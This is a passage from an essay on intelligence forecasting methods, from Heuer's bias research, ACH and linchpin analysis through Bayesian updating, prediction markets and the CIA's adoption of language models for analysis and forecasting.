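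MacEachin's study of the Polish crisis of 1980–81 adds that analysts can watch for the wrong event. Many were so focused on a possible Soviet invasion that they gave too little weight to signs that Poland's own government would impose martial law. Harold Ford's study of Vietnam shows how pressure from above can change an estimate. In early 1963 McCone, who had been right about Cuba, sent back a pessimistic draft. The drafters then consulted more hopeful officials and wrote in the final version that Communist progress had been blunted. *The Hazards of Single-Outcome Forecasting*, a 1984 article in *Studies*, found that the failed estimates it reviewed had typically involved a break with the past, and urged analysts to set out more than one possible outcome.

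### Heuer on the analyst's mind

Richards Heuer spent 24 years in the CIA's operations directorate before moving to analysis in 1975. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles he wrote between 1978 and 1986, which apply experiments from cognitive psychology to the work of analysts. Heuer thought mindsets were unavoidable because nobody could cope with the volume of reporting without some expectation of what matters. But people form mindsets quickly, from little information, and are slow to give them up.

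In one experiment, people watched blurred pictures of ordinary things, such as a fire hydrant, come slowly into focus. Those who started with a blurrier image, or looked at the blur for longer, needed a clearer picture before they could recognize the object. Heuer thought they had made an early guess and fitted each new detail to it. Analysts who follow a crisis from its first vague reports are in the same position, which may be why a newcomer sometimes notices a change that specialists have missed.

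More information can raise forecasters' confidence without making them more accurate. Eight experienced horse-race handicappers each chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 facts about a horse that they considered most useful, then predicted the results of 40 past races at each level of information. With five facts, their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. As they received more, their confidence rose steadily while their average accuracy stayed the same. Eight people is a small sample, and Heuer warned readers not to take such findings at face value. Extra detail about factors the analyst has already considered is the least likely kind of information to improve a forecast. Evidence that the analyst's whole picture is wrong is more likely to help, as when the photographs of October 14 settled a question that a thousand ground reports had left open.

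Hindsight distorts reviews after a failure. Psychologists gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Readers who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34 percent chance. Readers who were told that the British had won gave it 57 percent. Over six such experiments, with 547 people, learning that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled how likely it seemed.

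Forecasters similarly tend to remember their forecasts as more accurate than they were. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, 119 people estimated the chances of various outcomes. Three to six months later, 84 percent of those asked remembered giving higher odds than they had to things they believed had happened. Warning people about these biases did not remove them. The board that criticized the Cuba estimate may well have overrated how foreseeable the missiles were, and Kent's memory of weighing the evidence with an open mind is not strong evidence that he did. Heuer wanted agencies to compare written judgments systematically with outcomes, as the validity studies had tried to do.

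### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Since knowing about a bias does not cure it, Heuer proposed a procedure, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), in which analysts try to disprove hypotheses instead of confirming a favorite. He drew on an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason that showed how unnatural this is. Wason asked people to find the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6 by proposing sequences of their own. Most tested only sequences that fitted their first idea, such as ascending even numbers. The rule was any three ascending numbers, and only six of 29 people got it right at the first attempt.

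ACH has eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses, including any that lack evidence but that nobody has disproved.
2. List the evidence and arguments, including assumptions and things one would expect to see but does not.
3. Put the hypotheses across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side. Work across each row, asking how well the item fits each hypothesis.
4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary and remove evidence that fails to separate them.
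5. Work down each column, looking for evidence against the hypothesis. The one with the least against it is provisionally the most likely.
6. Ask what would change if the few decisive items were wrong, misleading or planted.
7. Report the likelihood of every hypothesis, including the less likely ones.
8. Name future events that would show that the judgment needs to change.

The third step depends on diagnostic evidence, meaning evidence that is more likely under one hypothesis than another. A fever is evidence that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. The following matrix illustrates the idea using Cuba. Its ratings are simplified, and no analyst made them in 1962.

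| Known or assumed on September 19, 1962 | Defense of Cuba only | Defense of Cuba plus a missile base | Diagnostic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-defense missiles are arriving | Fits | Fits | Weak |
| Moscow says the arms are defensive | Fits | Fits, since it would hide a base | Weak |
| Photographs show no long-range missiles | Fits | Fits, if work has barely begun | Weak |
| Moscow has been cautious in past crises | Fits | Fits poorly | Strong |
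| Moscow knows how angrily Washington would react | Fits | Fits poorly | Strong |

With these ratings, ACH favors the wrong hypothesis. But the matrix also shows that none of the physical evidence helped distinguish between the two hypotheses, and that the result depended on two arguments about how Soviet leaders thought. At the sixth step, analysts would have had to ask what they knew about either argument. The ratings are also open to dispute. McCone thought air-defense missiles made most sense as protection for something more valuable, so he would have marked the first row as strongly diagnostic. ACH cannot settle who was right, but it can show colleagues where they disagree.

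### Tests of ACH

A 2004 law required the use of structured analytic techniques, or set procedures for analysis, in American intelligence. The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The US government's *Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a handbook of these techniques, describes ACH as highly effective with large amounts of data. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) points out that the handbook cites no evidence for this.

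The researchers tested the claim with 50 British intelligence analysts, randomly divided into two groups. One group had just learned ACH and had to use it, while the control group had no ACH training and could work as it liked. Both groups judged how likely it was that a detained person belonged to each of four fictional tribes. They knew how common each tribe was and how often its members had each of twelve features, such as being under 40 or speaking a certain language, so the researchers could calculate the right answer. The ACH group was better at judging which features were useful, but the control group's probabilities were more consistent with one another and slightly more accurate. Neither group did well. Correcting the estimates statistically helped much more than ACH did. The researchers made each analyst's probabilities add up properly and then averaged them across analysts, which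 reduced the mean error by 61 percent.

In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined how the analysts in the same experiment had worked. Those trained in ACH did not follow all its steps, and they were less likely than the control group to take account of how common each tribe was. ACH has no step for considering such background rates.

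The scoring is another weakness. In the common version, analysts rate each item of evidence from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent) but add up only the negative numbers. Mandel and colleagues give an example in which one hypothesis has four items strongly in its favor and one strongly against it, for a score of −2. A rival with almost nothing in its favor and one item mildly against it scores −1 and ranks higher. Heuer, however, called the count of inconsistencies a rough ranking and insisted that analysts must decide for themselves rather than defer to the matrix.

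Other experiments have given ACH little support. Paul Lehner and colleagues found in 2008 that it reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes, in non-analysts but not in analysts. Martha Whitesmith found in 2019 that it reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrives. Karvetski and Mandel made the task more realistic in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2023) by using sources of varying reliability, but ACH users still had no advantage. Stephen Coulthart concluded in a 2017 review that ACH had a highly credible evidence base, but Mandel and colleagues consider the studies behind such claims too small or too poorly controlled to support them.

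Defenders can reply that ACH had aims besides accuracy. Heuer wanted the matrix to leave an "audit trail" of how the analyst reached a conclusion, and the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, list better teamwork and a record of the reasoning among the purposes of structured techniques. This reply is partly persuasive because the experiment did not test those aims. The British analysts worked alone with hypotheses and evidence they had been given, so the results could not show whether ACH helps a team think of a neglected possibility or a supervisor find a weak assumption. Those benefits need to be tested separately, and they would not justify telling analysts that ACH makes their probabilities more accurate.

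### Naming the linchpins

After taking over the analytical directorate in 1993, MacEachin spent weekends reading papers it had published. He estimated that about a third of those meant to help policymakers had no discernible argument for their judgments, and another third had a flawed one. His remedy, linchpin analysis, required less of analysts than ACH did. They had to identify the "drivers", the factors most likely to decide the outcome, and state their "linchpins", the assumptions about those drivers on which the forecast depended. They also had to say which developments would make a different outcome more likely.

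In a linchpin version of the Cuba estimate, analysts might have written that Soviet leaders would not install long-range missiles because they expected a forceful American response, and that the forecast would fail if those leaders doubted American resolve or thought they could finish the sites in secret. McCone and the Board would then have had a specific point to argue about. In 1979 the linchpin was that Soviet leaders thought a large invasion of Afghanistan would do them more harm than good. If analysts had written that down and listed the preparations that would contradict it, they would have found it harder to explain away antiaircraft guns at Bagram.

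Jack Davis, who practiced, taught and wrote about analysis at the CIA for four decades, did much to spread linchpin analysis. He wrote many of the notes that explained the new standards to analysts, and nearly all the directorate's analysts and managers took a course on the standards, "Tradecraft 2000", in 1996 and 1997. Davis did not expect analysts to work without a mindset, and observed in *Combating Mindset* that the CIA paid them to have one and that it served them well in most cases. In his 1999 introduction to Heuer's book, he reported that many analysts were using some form of linchpin analysis, but that poorly supported papers still appeared. He did not compare forecasts made with and without the method, so the case for it depends on its logic and on teachers' experience.

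Kent would have had doubts about the reform's use of several scenarios. He thought that a list of things the Soviets might do was of little use to a planner, and that analysts who always described the worst case would lose their audience or frighten it into bad decisions. Smith answers that since the mid-1990s senior policymakers have increasingly asked for several plausible scenarios, including unlikely ones with grave consequences. Kent's objection still applies to scenarios without probabilities, but it has less force against a forecast that gives a most likely outcome, states its probability and names the assumption that, if false, could make the forecast wrong.

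Analysts also need time to do this. Rob Johnston, an anthropologist, studied the agencies from the inside for *Analytic Culture in the US Intelligence Community*, which the Center published in 2005. He found that analysts had no common method and worked under constant pressure to produce short reports on current events.

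## Calculated forecasts, from Bayes' rule to AI

After filling in a matrix of hypotheses and evidence, an analyst still has to decide how much the evidence as a whole should change the odds of each hypothesis. By the early 1970s, some CIA analysts were using Bayes' rule to calculate this. Later analysts tried voting models and prediction markets, and the agency is now bringing language models into its analysis.

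### Updating the odds of war

Bayes' rule tells a forecaster how much to change a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a report is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose an analyst gives war a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and then receives a report that is three times more likely if war is coming. The odds become 3 to 4, which is three chances in seven, or about 43 percent. Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose 20 of 100 similar crises end in war, and such a report appears in 60 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest. It will appear in 12 crises that end in war and 16 that don't, so war follows in 12 of 28 cases, or about 43 percent.

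Jack Zlotnick's *Bayes Theorem for Analysis* explained the method to readers of *Studies*. In his example, foreign troops deploy to a border, and the analyst judges this twice as likely if war is imminent as if it is not. That would raise a 20 percent chance of imminent war to 33 percent. For each piece of evidence, the analyst gives a computer only this ratio, and the computer works out the new odds, so he never has to add up the evidence in his head.

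Fisk (1972), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, compared this method with the conventional one on a question whose answer was not yet known. In August 1969, after months of border clashes, analysts had to consider whether the Soviet Union would try to destroy China's young nuclear program within the next month. It did not, so the method that gave an attack the lower probability scored better. But a method that always underestimated danger would also have scored well, so this case is a poor basis for choosing a warning system.

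In *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, Nicholas Schweitzer described work on the risk of another Arab-Israeli war. He reported that Bayes' rule moved probabilities away from 50 percent faster and further than the analysts' own overall judgments did. This is useful in a warning system if the evidence is good, but it doesn't necessarily make the forecasts more accurate. Schweitzer also wrote that the method required mutually exclusive outcomes, a fairly rich flow of relevant reports, and an event that gives signs of its approach.

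By the later 1970s, Heuer headed a Methods and Forecasting Division in the CIA's Office of Regional and Political Analysis. He also edited a book on the agency's experience with quantitative methods. Bayesian analysis still never became routine, probably in large part because the method is demanding. Schweitzer's conditions exclude many questions that policymakers ask. Someone also has to choose the ratios, and experts who disagree about Soviet intentions will often disagree about the ratios too.

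Double counting is a more technical problem. If a second report has the same ratio of three and comes from an independent source, the odds rise to 9 to 4, or 69 percent. If it only repeats the first report, the probability should stay at 43 percent. Analysts often could not tell whether reports were independent, because contributions to estimates so often came without their sources.

The formula also cannot supply missing evidence. In the Cuban case, the physical evidence fit the hypotheses almost equally well, so the ratios would have been close to one and the estimators would have stayed near their starting odds.

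### Counting votes

Forecasts on some political questions depend less on a stream of reports than on what each party wants. The CIA made such forecasts with Policon, a commercial model that grew out of the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's work, and with FACTIONS, the agency's own version. In *FACTIONS and Policon* (1987), Stanley Feder wrote that analysts had applied Policon to more than 80 issues in over 30 countries since October 1982. These included what the Philippines would do about American bases and whether a dispute over wage indexing could bring down the Italian government.

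Analysts lay out the possible policies on a scale, place each political actor on it, and give each actor a weight that combines its influence with how much it cares about the issue. The model then compares each pair of policies by a vote in which every actor backs the one closer to its own position. The policy that beats all the others is the forecast.

Suppose a cabinet is deciding how far to cut a food subsidy. The labor unions want no cut (0) and have a weight of 30. The prime minister wants a 40 percent cut and also has a weight of 30. The finance ministry wants to abolish the subsidy (100) and has a weight of 40. In a vote between no cut and a 40 percent cut, the prime minister and the ministry prefer the 40 percent cut, which wins by 70 to 30. It also beats abolition by 60 to 40, because the unions side with the prime minister. The model predicts a 40 percent cut, although the ministry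 has the most weight and the weighted average of the three positions is 52.

The forecast can be very sensitive to the weights. If the analysts have underrated the ministry and its weight is really 52, with 24 for each of the others, the forecast jumps from 40 to 100. Rerunning the model with different weights shows which judgment matters most, much as linchpin analysis does in words.

Feder compared the models' forecasts with conventional ones, counting a forecast as a hit on the target if it was broadly right and as a bull's-eye if it got the precise outcome. Both methods hit the target about 90 percent of the time, but the models hit the bull's-eye about twice as often. CIA analysts supplied the positions and weights, so the models seem to have drawn more precise forecasts from knowledge the agency already had. The test was loose, however. Feder worked with the models he was assessing,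 "broadly right" could be judged generously, and the forecasts lacked the probabilities needed to calculate a Brier score.

### Markets and crowds

A prediction market derives a forecast from trades rather than from a model of the actors. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays, for example, one dollar if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If the price is 43 cents, a trader who thinks the chance is 60 percent expects to gain 17 cents by buying, and buying pushes the price up. The price can therefore serve as a rough measure of the probability that traders collectively assign to the event.

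The Pentagon's research agency had planned a market of this kind on Middle Eastern politics. In July 2003 two senators denounced it as betting on terrorism, and the Pentagon canceled it the next day. Puong Fei Yeh revived the idea in *Studies* with *Using Prediction Markets to Enhance US Intelligence Capabilities* (2006). He pointed to the Iowa Electronic Markets, where small bets on American elections had often come closer to the result than polls. Yeh wanted markets to supplement analysis. They bring together knowledge scattered across many offices, and a trader gains nothing by agreeing with a superior who is wrong. But a market price doesn't explain the reasons for a forecast, which is a drawback for policymakers.

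The intelligence agencies later ran their own classified prediction market. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner's *Comparative Evaluation of the Forecast Accuracy of Analysis Reports and a Prediction Market* (2018) compared its forecasts with those in analysts' reports. Few of the reports gave numbers, so readers judged what probability each report implied for the questions traded on the market. The market was clearly more accurate. This is the most direct evidence for Yeh's proposal, but it does not show that a market could replace analysts, because the traders worked in the agencies and could learn from finished reports. Some of the reports' error may also have come from the readers' judgments.

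Crowds can also forecast without trading. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people in the Good Judgment Project either to trade in a market or to state probabilities, and compared their forecasts on 261 events. The market beat a plain average of the stated probabilities. But when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and moved the average away from 50 percent, the combined forecasts of people working in teams beat the market. An agency that finds betting distasteful could therefore collect probabilities from its analysts and combine them by formula.

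### From Becker's computer to language models

The journal's writers were discussing machine help long before these experiments. In the winter of 1960 Joseph Becker, a pioneer of information technology, described in *Studies* how computers might help store, find and translate documents. He suggested matching incoming cables against a "profile" of words for each analyst. He expected the change to take five to seven years and cost perhaps tens of millions of dollars, and he thought much of the trouble would come from retraining staff and converting records. He insisted that the machine did not think. According to *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), the CIA was soon watching Soviet work on AI too, including a system that learned to assess the severity of burns.

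Kenneth Malphurs, a senior CIA analyst, revisited Becker's article in *Studies in Intelligence Vol. 70, No. 2* (2026). He had an AI model replace "computer" with "AI" and change as little else as possible. The passages on training, staffing and fear of the machine "taking over" still read plausibly. The passages on hardware became absurd, and Becker's remark that good machine translation might be many years away now looked like an overly cautious forecast. Malphurs concluded that the hardest questions are more about the institution than the machine. His exercise is an engaging way to compare the two debates, but it doesn't show whether AI makes an analyst's judgments more accurate.

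### What the journal's authors want from AI

Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, who have backgrounds in the CIA's digital directorate, make the most ambitious proposal. Their *Emergent Intelligence* (2025) calls for teams of people and AI systems to replace the traditional sequence of collecting, processing, analyzing and distributing information. At first AI would take over repetitive work while officers checked the results. Later it would help develop hypotheses, and eventually it would monitor world events, plan strategy and find openings to influence adversaries. The article promises policymakers a "quantifiable advantage" but does not estimate its size, and it acknowledges that the plan depends on substantial advances in AI.

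Russo (2026), in *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?*, objects that such a system could blur the line between analyzing events and advocating a policy. It would also worsen Abbot Smith's old problem, that an estimate can prevent the event it predicts. If a team forecasts a coup, works to stop it and no coup follows, the team can claim success even if a coup was never likely. It would at least have to record beforehand what it expected to happen without its intervention, and even then nobody could observe what would have happened.

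Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University, writing in the same CIA issue as Malphurs, argues that a language model influences how analysts frame a problem before they reach any conclusion. It can produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses in confident prose, and a busy analyst may accept them. Junior analysts may miss out on the arguments with mentors that teach them judgment, and everyone may drift toward the most conventional interpretation. Pfaff wants analysts to mark what AI contributed and describe the prompts they used. She also recommends using several models and reviewing cases in which AI led to a mistake.

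Pfaff also says that AI cannot think, and notes that a language model, if asked, will answer that it cannot generate new knowledge. A model's description of itself is weak evidence, and by 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system built on language models, had found new mathematical constructions. But her warning does not depend on whether AI can think. A machine that usually reasons well may be harder to supervise than one that reasons poorly, because its errors are rarer and its readers are less alert.

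She and Malphurs disagree about how new the problem is. He sees AI as another powerful tool for the profession to absorb, while she thinks treating it as just another tool overlooks its effect on reasoning. They agree that its prose can sound too certain. Malphurs used a model to help draft his article and found that it readily produced text that sounded authoritative where it should have sounded uncertain. This is a serious fault in a forecast, because a confident tone can hide the fact that the probability is only 55 percent.

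The contributors also disagree about speed. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier warns that without radical change the agencies could become obsolete before they notice. Edmondson responds to the general enthusiasm for speed in *Judgment Under Tempo*, arguing that platforms built for quick, readable output can erode deeper understanding, usually without causing an immediate error. If he is right, an agency that measured only how many reports it produced and how fast would miss the damage.

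*AI and Expertise*, written under the pen name William Martin, describes intelligence as delegation by policymakers, who cannot attend a foreign government's meetings or inspect its missiles and so rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret for them. An analyst who hands some of the interpretation to a model adds another step to this delegation. The policymaker then needs to know whose judgment the final probability represents, and Pfaff's labels are meant to show this.

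These are mostly arguments about how to organize the work. Pfaff draws on other people's research, and Malphurs reports one informal exercise. Like Grunspan and colleagues, they don't compare forecasts made with and without AI.

### AI in the CIA's own analysis

The agency is adopting AI without waiting for such a comparison. In April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that it had used AI to produce an intelligence report without human involvement, apparently the first such report, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). He expected "AI co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. Under the plan described in *CIA moves to embed AI across intelligence workflows*, these assistants would draft assessments and look for patterns, and officers would make the final judgments. The CIA already has a system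 called OSIRIS that summarizes public sources and answers analysts' questions through a chatbot, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*.

The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has defended adopting AI quickly. *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes him as saying that a risk-free approach to new technology does not exist. He is right, but an agency can correct its course only if it measures how well its AI performs. The fully automated report shows that a model can complete the task, but judging the model's forecasts would require stated probabilities and a record of what happened.

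Leaving the final judgment to an officer is also a weaker safeguard if the officer tends to accept whatever the assistant writes. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), by Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 991 people answered forecasting questions with a language model to consult. One version of the assistant followed good forecasting practice, while the researchers had told another to be overconfident and to neglect background rates. Both improved people's accuracy by roughly a quarter compared with a control group, whose weaker model offered no forecasts. So even a flawed assistant can help, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of Pfaff. But the participants were mostly members of the public answering a handful of questions, and experienced analysts may gain less from an assistant and lose more by deferring to it.

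### How well language models forecast

Testing a model on past events is risky because its training data may include the outcomes. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, therefore uses questions about events that have not yet happened. They cover subjects such as armed conflict and economic figures, and some come from prediction markets. In October 2025 the institute reported a difficulty-adjusted Brier score (lower is better) of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The best language model in the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101.

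A month later, Rohan Alur and colleagues reported in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) that their system, built around language models, matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench. The system searches the news, produces several forecasts, uses another model to reconcile them, and then adjusts the result statistically because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50 percent. The Canadian intelligence analysts' forecasts had the same fault, and Mandel and Barnes proposed a similar correction. On a harder set of questions from busy prediction markets, the system was less accurate than the market price. Combining the two was more accurate than using the market price alone, so the system's forecasts contained information that the traders had missed.

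These scores probably understate what current models can do, because much stronger ones have appeared since. It is less clear how well the results apply to the CIA's work. The organizers of such tests write precise questions with deadlines, and much of the relevant evidence is public. CIA analysts often have to decide what to ask, and they use secret reports from sources who may be lying. Within those limits, language models now have a better-documented forecasting record than most intelligence agencies.

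A model that helps write estimates must also handle Kent's vocabulary. Catarina Belem and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), asked ten models what probability a speaker had in mind when calling a statement "probable" or "unlikely". Seven gave answers much like people's. But whether the statement was actually true affected the models' answers far more than people's, because the models mixed information about the world with what the speaker believed.

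This could distort a summary in an intelligence agency. If an analyst writes that a coup is "unlikely" but other information raises the model's estimate, the summary may give higher odds than the analyst meant. The model's own estimate could be useful, but it should appear as a separate forecast. Software can avoid the problem by storing the percentage each analyst enters and looking up the matching term in Directive 203. Readers would then see both the number and the word, and no model would have to interpret "unlikely."
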